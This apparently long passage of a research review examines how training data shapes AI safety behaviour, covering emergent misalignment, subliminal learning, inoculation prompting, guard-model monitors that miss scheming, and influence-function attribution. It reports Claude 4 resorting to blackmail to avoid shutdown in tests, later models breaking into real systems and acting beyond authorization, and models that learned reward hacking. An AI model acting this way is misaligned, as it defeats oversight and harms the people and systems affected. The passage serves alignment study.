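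On the two-option scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study and smaller still on the textbook scenarios. The researchers then ran seven sets of chat tests that were less similar to the documents, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. On five of the seven, the copy trained on documents about good behavior and the copy trained on documents about bad behavior scored about the same. The first copy did better on a blackmail test, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model used tools, such as impossible coding problems that encourage cheating, all three copies had about the same average score.

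On every chat test, both copies trained on the documents did at least as well as the copy trained without them. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may have made the topic more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If so, the apparent benefit of principled documents in other studies could come partly from their subject rather than their principles. A control model trained on documents about misbehavior could test for this, but Anthropic's document experiments did not include one.

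The experiment's 340 million tokens may have been too few for a model of this size, and developers would normally add safety training that might build on the documents. OpenAI also tested only fictional scenarios about AI conduct, not advice or discussions of a constitution. Because of these limits, the experiment doesn't refute Anthropic's results. But it weakens the case that *Alignment Pretraining* seemed to make, because documents that improved answers to multiple-choice questions had no consistent effect on conduct when the tests looked different.

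### How long the behavior lasts

Retention depends heavily on what the later training teaches. Kutasov and colleagues trained some versions of a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, then trained these and other versions with reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents scored better throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless conduct, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The result shows that the documents still add something after later safety training, but it is much weaker evidence about whether their effect would survive training on unrelated tasks.

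Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, directly tested the effect of unrelated training. They chose to teach compassion for animals because ordinary safety training rarely covers it. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents, such as institutional reports that treat animal welfare as part of good practice, and another on questions with compassionate answers. On 26 new questions that call for moral reasoning about animals, the document-trained version scored 77 percent and the other scored 40 percent. Training on the documents also increased compassion toward humans, although the documents did not discuss humans. After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training, the document-trained version's advantage had disappeared.

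The 37-point advantage is hard to attribute to the format, because the documents gave the model about 5.1 million relevant tokens to learn from and the answers gave it only 0.19 million. The documents are also hard to classify as "broad" or "templated". Brazilek and Tidmarsh produced them from a single template, filling in one of 50 institutions, 40 domains, 8 document types and 7 styles of reasoning, and deliberately repeated phrases such as "sentient beings". An auditor could call them templated because of their shared wording or broad because of their range of topics. An auditor who chose "broad" would have been right about the new questions, but wrong about retention if they also expected the behavior to last.

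The refusals that Zhang and colleagues studied, including those learned from natural replies, also weakened after harmless fine-tuning, so this kind of loss isn't limited to behavior learned from documents about values. But *Alignment Pretraining* reports that the effects of its documents persisted through "benign capability tampering" (later training with no harmful aim). OpenAI, however, used documents from the same collection and found that the effects of those about misbehaving AIs tended to disappear after training on reasoning tasks. Origin may affect how quickly a behavior fades, but the evidence on documents is mixed.

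### Variety without principles

If broad data helps, its variety may account for part of the effect, whether or not the data includes reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this in reinforcement learning. They added longer system prompts and tool descriptions to simple chat exercises in refusing harmful requests, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, but models trained on a mixture that included these versions improved somewhat faster on the honeypots. Perhaps the variety taught the model that its safety training still applies when tools are available, a lesson missing from Claude 4's training.

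Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested variety more carefully in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They studied guard models, which read a conversation and judge whether it is safe. They trained their own on about 85,000 labeled conversations, deliberately leaving out seven kinds of failure, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about tool use. Each guard model's threshold allowed it to mistakenly flag 1 percent of familiar safe conversations. A version built on Gemma 2 9B caught 91 percent of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of only 39 percent across the seven omitted kinds. It caught 83 percent of conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user and none of those with insecure code.

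Adding more kinds of failure to the training data might help either because one of them resembles the failure being tested or because the variety teaches a more general idea of what is unsafe. Feng and colleagues found a way to separate these explanations. To test scheming, for instance, they trained six guard models, each with one of the other six failures added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. They then trained a single guard model with all six failures added. Both setups benefit if scheming resembles one of the added failures, but only the single model learned from all six kinds together, so if it catches more scheming than the six models combined, the variety itself has helped.

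The single model caught many more cases of scheming and hidden tool use. The two arrangements performed about equally on most other failures, and the researchers conclude that the benefit of variety is not robust. The comparison may slightly understate that benefit. Six guard models that each flag 1 percent of safe conversations can together flag up to 6 percent, which gives the group more chances to catch unsafe ones too.

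A guard model also differs from an assistant in that it has to recognize misconduct in someone else's conversation, while an assistant has to avoid misconduct during its own task. An assistant might recognize blackmail and still commit it, as some of Claude's reasoning in the honeypots shows. The results for guard models are therefore only indirect evidence about how assistants behave, but they do count against the general assumption that more varied safety data will cover whatever the developers failed to foresee.

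### Released models

Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved on the original tests. Later models have still misbehaved in other settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a UK AI Security Institute test. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that the testers could measure their abilities. Anthropic blames its own operational security in part, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

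That willingness is close to the fault the advice data was meant to correct. The incidents show that a model can score perfectly on fictional dilemmas and still commit serious misconduct in a technical task. The training may still have helped, since no one has compared these models with otherwise identical ones that never learned from such data.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), a researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This overall judgment is more pessimistic than Anthropic's training experiments might suggest. It is also a significant concession from a company that relies on character training, one of the broadest approaches developers have. The judgment is consistent with the honeypot results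 if data about principles carries over further than demonstrations do, but not far enough to be relied on.

### Predicting from data about principles

Every experiment here used forward inference, and none started from an attribution score. The results favor training on data that explains good conduct over data that only demonstrates it, especially when the explanations address a known fault. They are mixed on whether the behavior survives later training on other tasks.

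The same results would be less useful to an auditor working backward from a finished model. If attribution worked perfectly and traced the model's good conduct to advice for users in dilemmas, the auditor would find varied requests, wording that differed from the test, and replies that gave reasons, and would call the origin broad. That description fits both the advice that left misbehavior at 1 percent and the version without the final rewriting, which left it at 19 percent.

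## Narrow data with wide effects, and the same data with different effects

The two versions of Anthropic's advice data were equally broad but had very different effects. This is only weak evidence against the premise that broad data and templated data teach rules that generalize differently, because breadth might still help when other things are equal. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which data on one narrow subject changes a model's behavior almost everywhere, and from others in which identical examples lead to different behavior.

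### Bad code and broad misconduct

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding exchanges. In each one, a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, dropped to 47.4 percent. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

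In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the effect in open models by training four of them on the same insecure code. A judge model rated their answers to 2,000 ordinary user prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil), and the average was 28.

The coding exchanges are narrow but not strictly templated, since the requests and the code vary. They don't share wording or subject matter with questions about history or medicine, and they show an action without giving reasons for it. An auditor who traced a model's bad code to these exchanges would reasonably expect more bad code, but would have little reason to expect the model to praise Nazis.

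*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an explanation from Soligo and colleagues. A model can fit the bad examples by learning to misbehave only in their domain or in general. The general solution is easier to reach because it is more efficient (a parameter change of a given size lowers the training loss further) and more stable (the loss rises less when the parameters are disturbed). On this account, how broadly the learned behavior generalizes depends on which solutions are easy for a particular model to reach, which the range of the examples doesn't determine.

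Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning rate schedule while training on risky financial advice, looking for an easy way to reach the narrow solution. No run produced a model that fitted the training data equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. They tested only one model and one dataset, and other training methods might still find such a solution.

Harmless examples can also cause broad misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced emergent misalignment by training on unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, but not by training on popular ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from the website StackExchange. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted ones caused more. The upvoted answers are very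 unlikely to have taught malice. More likely, almost any further training erodes some of a model's earlier safety training. If so, part of what looks like wide generalization is the loss of that earlier training.

### How far the effect reaches

Emergent misalignment affects a wide range of prompts, but unevenly. Li, Dai and colleagues took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far each lay from the average training prompt, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best. But the pattern appeared in many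 layers and was nearly absent before fine-tuning.

This gives the argument from origin some support, since behavior learned from narrow data does weaken with distance. However, this distance is measured in the model's activations and may not match an auditor's judgment of similarity. Changing the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code with the same content, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. Adding random tokens to the end of a test question also changed how harmful the answers were by a wide margin, and distance did not predict which additions would do so.

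To separate the effects of subject and task, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 datasets of harmful replies, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They then tested each fine-tuned model on every combination. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. For example, models trained on harmful tutoring misbehaved much more as tutors, in all three subjects, than models trained on harmful critiques did. For an auditor judging the breadth of this data, the range of tasks therefore matters more than the range of subjects.

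### Traits from unrelated data

In subliminal learning, the training data has no visible connection to the behavior. Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls. Students also became misaligned when trained on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

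The trait passed on only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Some algebra suggests why. Let *δ* be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and suppose the student still has the original parameters. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each parameter. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

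$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where *η* is the step size. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input was about, and usually moves some way along it. If the student started from different parameters, its *J* would be different and nothing would guarantee this. The algebra doesn't show that a preference for owls will appear, only that the student's parameters drift in the direction that produced one.

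Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original parameters and training a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a setting called the rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer of a preference was strongest at intermediate ranks, weakened at very low and very high ones, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The table shows how often the student's answers contained "wolf" when the teacher preferred wolves, with the rank held constant.

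| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with "You are Qwen..." | Tested with no prompt | Tested with "You are ChatGPT..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A student model trained on these numbers could show a very strong preference for wolves or almost none, depending on one line of text that mentions neither wolves nor numbers.

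Askin and colleagues found stronger transfer with ordinary requests. Their misaligned Llama teachers gave harmful answers 83 percent of the time on average. Students trained on the teachers' replies, after a filter removed any harmful ones, gave harmful answers 58 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the original model. When the replies were solutions to math problems, the students' rate was 26 percent. These experiments also used LoRA, so they don't show that the transfer would survive full fine-tuning.

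Another experiment separately varied which misaligned model wrote the replies and which supplied the next-token probabilities that the student learned to match. One model had been trained to be a harmful medical tutor, the other on harmful sports summaries. When the medical model supplied the probabilities, the student misbehaved 53 percent of the time after training on the medical model's replies and 52 percent after training on the sports model's. When the sports model supplied them, the rates were 13 and 16 percent, respectively. In both cases, who wrote the replies made little difference. One could count the probabilities as part of the training data, but then nobody could judge a behavior's origin by reading the texts.

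Subliminal learning poses more of a problem for classifying sources than for finding them. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues showing that the transfer depends on a small set of tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. A gradient method might identify those tokens. If it did, an auditor would have a correct list of sources but could not classify it as broad or templated, because random numbers are not related to owls in meaning or wording.

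### The same answers to a different request

Betley and colleagues also trained models on a second control dataset, in which the assistant gave the same insecure code but users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Those models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the assistant's replies alone can't explain the broad misconduct seen with the original dataset. They suggest that a request for flawed code explains the assistant's answer without any bad intentions.

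In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it when they use the model. Tan and colleagues tested this with math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits when fine-tuned on these answers without an added instruction. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

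The same method nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from insecure code when the added line was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". A longer instruction telling the model that its code often has a subtle error also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention the error did not, so the meaning of the instruction mattered. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad replies less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

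One of their experiments shows that an instruction's effect can depend on what the model learned earlier. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, adding "You are Bob" to the capitalized Spanish answers worked about as well as telling the model to speak Spanish. Without the earlier training, the model would have had no basis for connecting Bob with Spanish. The method was less reliable for Alice, a name they had taught the model to associate with capitals.

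These interventions prevent some of the misconduct and hide some of it. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after training it on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 percent. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction also misbehaved under harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", while the original model did not. An auditor who used only the standard questions could easily conclude that a change of context had removed a behavior when it had only narrowed the conditions under which the behavior appears.

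### What the model read beforehand

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, kept the fine-tuning data identical and varied the documents the model was trained on beforehand. A model spec describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Their method trains a model on synthetic documents about its spec between pretraining and fine-tuning.

Researchers wrote two specs that justified the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One appealed to affordability and the other to American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the copy trained on the American culture spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural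 questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese preferences showed the corresponding values less strongly, so both stages contributed.

An auditor who read only the fine-tuning data would have to describe the two models the same way, and would be wrong about at least one. If the auditor also scored the earlier documents, the difference would be obvious. The cheese experiment is therefore evidence against judging a behavior's origin from one stage of training, but much weaker evidence against tracing the behavior through all stages.

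The method also worked on a safety behavior. The fine-tuning data consisted of simple conversations without tools, but the test resembled the email scenario in which Claude 4 had sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning, no spec documents | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

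The percentages are rates of misaligned conduct. Qwen3-32B reached a rate near zero without the documents when it was fine-tuned on enough data that included written reasoning, so the documents may help less in larger training runs. The spec also discussed self-preservation and why a model should accept being replaced, which is close to the fault the test measures.

Some of these results favor the argument from origin. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared a spec of bare rules with two longer specs of equal length, one that explained the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this misuse fell from 20 percent with the bare rules to 12 percent with the detailed rules and 2 percent with the explanations. Explanations also seem to have helped in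 Anthropic's experiments with Claude.

Training a model on documents doesn't always change what it learns from later training, even when the model can state and defend the belief the documents taught. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to use synthetic documents in place of an inoculation prompt. The documents taught a model that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers) is compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief under direct questioning, in debate and when judging its own hacks. But when it learned to hack, the documents did not prevent misalignment from spreading, whereas inoculation prompts kept misalignment close to the level in models that never hacked.

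### What varied training favors

Varied training may teach a model a rule that works in many situations but isn't the one the developers wanted. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and do that.

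A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gets 1,000 training updates, divided equally among several environments. Each environment has its own trick for scoring well, while reward-seeking works in all of them. Each update adds 0.01 to the strength of every strategy that works in that environment. Each trick starts at a strength of −2 because it comes naturally to the model, while reward-seeking is rare and starts at −8.

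| Environments | Final strength of each trick | Final strength of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | −1 | 2 |

Variety divides the practice among more tricks, so each trick gets less, and with enough variety the general strategy overtakes them. The starting values also matter, since a rarer general strategy needs more variety to overtake the tricks. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, reports this trade-off in a more detailed toy model. The calculation doesn't favor bad strategies, because doing what the user wants would grow stronger in the same way wherever it earned reward.

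A trait can even spread without helping the model to score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, a trait's average value *z* changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where *w* is reproductive success, or in this setting how strongly training reinforces a reply. In a toy simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that had no effect on the reward still became more common when it tended to accompany high quality, and less common when it tended to accompany low quality. If polite replies happened to be more accurate, rewarding accuracy would make a model more polite. An auditor reading the rewarded replies would see both properties and couldn't tell which one had earned the reward.

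Evidence about reward-seeking in real models is mixed. Apollo Research reports that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards shifted its behavior toward its grader's preferences by 86 percent on average, compared with 33 percent for the unmodified model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried a similar test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Neither comparison varied how diverse the training was, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

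### Are these cases exceptions?

Defenders of the premise can reply that most of these cases involve misbehavior or unusual training, and that a general tendency can hold despite exceptions. Smokers who live to 95 don't refute the link between smoking and early death. Broad data might usually teach more robust rules even if a few datasets have unexpected effects.

Wide effects from narrow data don't seem limited to misbehavior, since preferences about cheese and answering in Spanish are both harmless. Good conduct can also spread from narrow data. When Askin and colleagues trained their misaligned models on good replies from a single combination of subject and task, almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero. This training may have revived earlier safety training instead of teaching anything new, so it is weaker evidence about a model learning good conduct for the first time.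 A better example of such learning is Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animals, which also increased compassion toward humans.

The point about unusual training is partly right, since developers rarely fine-tune a chatbot on nothing but bad code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90 percent of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard questions. The rate was 25 percent when they asked the model to put its answer in a Python string, and with that format it was still 22 percent when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. A GPT-4o model trained on poisonous recipes for fish and safe recipes for everything else gave no misaligned answers about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers about boredom on a fishing trip were misaligned.

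In more realistic mixtures, then, the effects of narrow data are more confined to situations that resemble the training, much as the premise would predict. But the misconduct in those situations can still be worse than anything in the data, and a cue as minor as the format of an answer can trigger it. Other methods in these experiments are ordinary parts of development. Companies routinely train one model on another's outputs, and Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, so an auditor can't assume that a finished chatbot was trained without these methods.

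As with smoking, the premise can still support a claim about tendencies. In the experiments on templated refusals, models trained on fixed refusals gave more harmful replies on average than models trained on natural ones. Researchers designed many of the experiments discussed here to find surprising cases, so the results don't measure how common such cases are. Still, the results make it risky to predict one model's behavior confidently from a tendency across datasets, especially when the auditor knows little about how that model was trained.

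Two further results suggest how much generalization depends on the model itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded a model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning it on bad data. These activations predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how well-behaved the answers were after fine-tuning. But the same model behaved differently after training on different datasets, so its starting point wasn't enough to predict the outcome either. Askin and colleagues varied the pretraining data in a small artificial world where each task had an "aligned" and a "misaligned" answer. On the hardest task, misalignment learned in one domain appeared in others about 7 percent of the time when misaligned answers made up a third of the pretraining data, and 15 percent when they made up all of it. On the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15 and 18 percent.

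How a behavior generalizes therefore depends on the examples, the context in which they appear, and what the model had already learned. A claim about a behavior's origin that describes only the examples doesn't give an auditor enough information to predict how the behavior will generalize.

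## Do attribution scores find the data a behavior depends on?

An auditor who knew a model's whole training history would still have to identify which examples caused a given behavior. One objection to using gradient-based scores for this is that they only measure how similar gradients are. A dialogue in which an assistant refuses to write a smear and an encyclopedia article on libel might produce similar gradients simply because both draw on what the model knows about reputations and lawsuits. The article would then score high even if the model had learned to refuse from other data. On this view, a ranking by influence is a list of correlations, and an auditor can learn no more about causes from it than from a list of similarly worded texts.

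### The gradient as an update

The reply is that a training gradient differs from other features two texts might share. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, describe it as the update the model would make by training on the example. A small step of size *η* on example *z* moves the parameters by −*η*∇L(*z*), so the loss on the query *q* changes by about

$$\Delta L(q) \approx -\,\eta\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,\nabla L(z)$$

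When the gradients point in similar directions, the training step makes the refusal more probable. This prediction is causal because it concerns the result of an intervention, and researchers can test it by taking the step.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues ran this kind of test on small models trained from scratch (*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, 2026). They had a model trained on Wikipedia write short texts. For each text, they used several methods to find the 20 most influential training passages, then took one training step on those passages. The probability of the text changed by 9 percent on average with random passages and by 10 percent with passages from TrackStar, a gradient method. It changed by 68 percent with passages chosen for shared words, and by 77 percent with their own method, which briefly trains the model toward and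 away from the text and looks for passages whose loss changes most. They counted changes in either direction, and they ran TrackStar without part of its curvature correction, which may have worsened its results. Still, a gradient method can fail even a one-step test if its approximations are poor enough.

The reply doesn't extend to methods that compare activations or wording, since similarity of that kind doesn't imply any particular update.

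The reply also doesn't fully show that the refusal depends on the libel article. Training on the article once more might make the refusal slightly more probable, as the score predicts, regardless of how the model first learned to refuse.

### Small changes around a finished model

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what influence functions estimate in neural networks. Their answer is the proximal Bregman response function. Starting from the finished parameters *θ<sub>s</sub>*, it looks for the parameters *θ* that minimize

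$$D(\theta,\theta_s)\;-\;\varepsilon\,L(z;\theta)\;+\;\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

The middle term pushes the model to forget example *z*, and *ε* sets how strongly. The other two terms limit other changes. *D* measures how far the new model's predictions on the training data depart from the finished model's, and the last term penalizes any movement of the parameters. The score therefore estimates what would happen if the finished model forgot one example a little and otherwise stayed the same.

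Bae and colleagues compared this with retraining. They trained image classifiers on a tenth of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They then deleted one random image at a time and measured the change in test loss. The table gives the rank correlation between the change that influence functions predicted and the change measured after each procedure.

| Network | Retrained from the start | Trained further from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
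|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The scores were nearly useless for predicting the effect of removing one image and retraining from scratch. This is a hard test, because one image in thousands makes so little difference that chance variation in training can hide it. Removing more examples would make the effect easier to detect, but Bae and colleagues found that it also sharply increases the error from approximating the change as linear.

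"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" argues that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people assumed, and that this question is better for some purposes. People assumed that influence functions estimate how a model would change if it were retrained without an example. Further training without the example changes a model partly because it has trained for longer, which has nothing to do with the example. Someone looking for mislabeled images can ignore that effect, but an auditor tracing a refusal has to account for the other differences between the two questions, because an origin claim concerns how the model came to refuse.

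A model with one parameter *w* shows how far apart the two questions can be. Let the model refuse when *w* is positive and comply when it is negative, and suppose training starts at *w* = 0 and minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{4}w^4-\tfrac{1}{2}w^2-0.1\,w$$

The first two terms create two minima, near −1 and 1. The last term determines which minimum training reaches. Suppose this term is the sum of −0.2*w* from a set of essays about harm and +0.1*w* from other data.

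| | Value of *w* |
|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 1.05 |
| Influence estimate after removing the essays | 0.96 |
| Trained further from the finished model without the essays | 0.95 |
| Trained again from 0 without the essays | −1.05 |

The influence estimate is nearly right about how the finished model would behave if the essays' effect were removed, but it is completely wrong about how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without them. An auditor relying on the estimate would conclude that the essays hardly mattered, even though the model refuses only because it was trained on them.

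Large language models have this problem too. Grosse and colleagues adopted the same interpretation of influence functions for their models, so their scores for the shutdown reply concern small changes to a trained model. Only retraining can show whether such scores also identify the data that made a difference during training.

### Recovering a known cause

Attribution scores are easiest to test when researchers already know which data caused a behavior. Reddy and colleagues took two models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and collected their harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. Training on secure code doesn't cause this misalignment, so a good score should rank the insecure examples higher.

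The measure was the AUC, which here is the chance that a random insecure example ranks above a random secure one. It was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 0.5. In the Qwen model, the secure example ranked higher about four times in ten. The link between the code and the harmful answers was detectable in both models, but an auditor reading individual examples from the Qwen ranking could easily blame code that hadn't contributed to those answers.

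Rosser and Lee tested several methods on a similar problem. They trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, which made it misaligned. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained without them.

| How they chose the examples | Bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
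| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Trait direction in the activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading the texts | 97% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC attribution scores were barely better than chance at finding the bad advice, although they found slightly more of it than activation similarity did. Having another model read the data worked best, an approach that works when the bad examples are recognizably bad from their text.

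Influence scores did better when every training example looked harmful. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice and asked whether some examples contributed more than others to the broad misalignment that followed. To build the query, they sampled ten answers to each test question, had a judge model score them, and weighted each answer's gradient by how far the answer's score was above or below the average for that question. Features common to all the answers, such as being in English, therefore tended to cancel out.

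Training on the full dataset gave a misalignment rate of about 45 percent. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed it. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. For comparison, removing the fifth rated most harmful by WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful content, made no significant difference. Each result is an average over 12 training runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

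Models trained on the most influential tenth of the data, as ranked by influence score, had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than models trained on a random tenth. For the least influential tenth, the rate was about 20 points lower than for a random tenth. The rates for the tenths in between mostly followed the ranking. This is probably the best evidence that influence scores can predict the results of actual training.

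Paulo and colleagues don't know why the top examples matter more. A judge model rated the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the user's vulnerability. More influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing training examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. An auditor could therefore rank the examples accurately and still not know what the top ones have in common, which would make it very hard to classify their origin as broad or templated.

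### Behaviors with many sufficient causes

Removing the most influential fifth of the bad advice left most of the misalignment in place. Training on a random 5 percent of the data, about 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. No particular fifth of the dataset was necessary, though some examples taught the behavior more effectively than others.

When data is this redundant, "the data a behavior depends on" can mean either the examples the behavior needs or examples that are enough to produce it. Removing examples tests whether they are needed, and training on them alone or adding them to other data tests whether they are enough.

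The distinction helps explain why Rosser and Lee so rarely found that removing the highest-ranked texts changed a behavior more than removing random ones. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and looked at seven behaviors, including presenting both sides of an issue, using bold text, and assuring users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the training texts contained such assurances, yet removing the 10 percent of texts ranked highest for them didn't make the model give them less often. Removing all the bold formatting from the data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either. When they trained on coding problems alone, the model still came to present both sides and lean liberal.

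Their best guess is that the model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any chat-format fine-tuning brings the persona out. If so, the fine-tuning examples that look like the behavior aren't its source. An auditor who searched only the fine-tuning data would find relevant texts and wrongly conclude that the behavior came from them.

Refusal, the most important of the seven for safety, was the main exception. Training on coding problems alone didn't increase it. Removing the texts that a judge model or a trait direction ranked highest for refusal reduced it, and adding the top quarter of those texts to the coding problems brought it back. The result would be stronger with a comparison to adding a random quarter, which would also contain some refusals. Still, the removal and addition tests both point to the same data, and few other claims about the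 origin of a safety behavior have that much support.

Luo and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they used influence scores to study refusal. They changed 2.5 percent of OLMo 2 7B's fine-tuning examples in several ways, each time comparing the effect of changing the top-ranked, bottom-ranked, or random examples. The table gives the retrained model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The model trained on the unchanged data scored 84.1 percent.

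| Change to the examples | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Given double weight | 81.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
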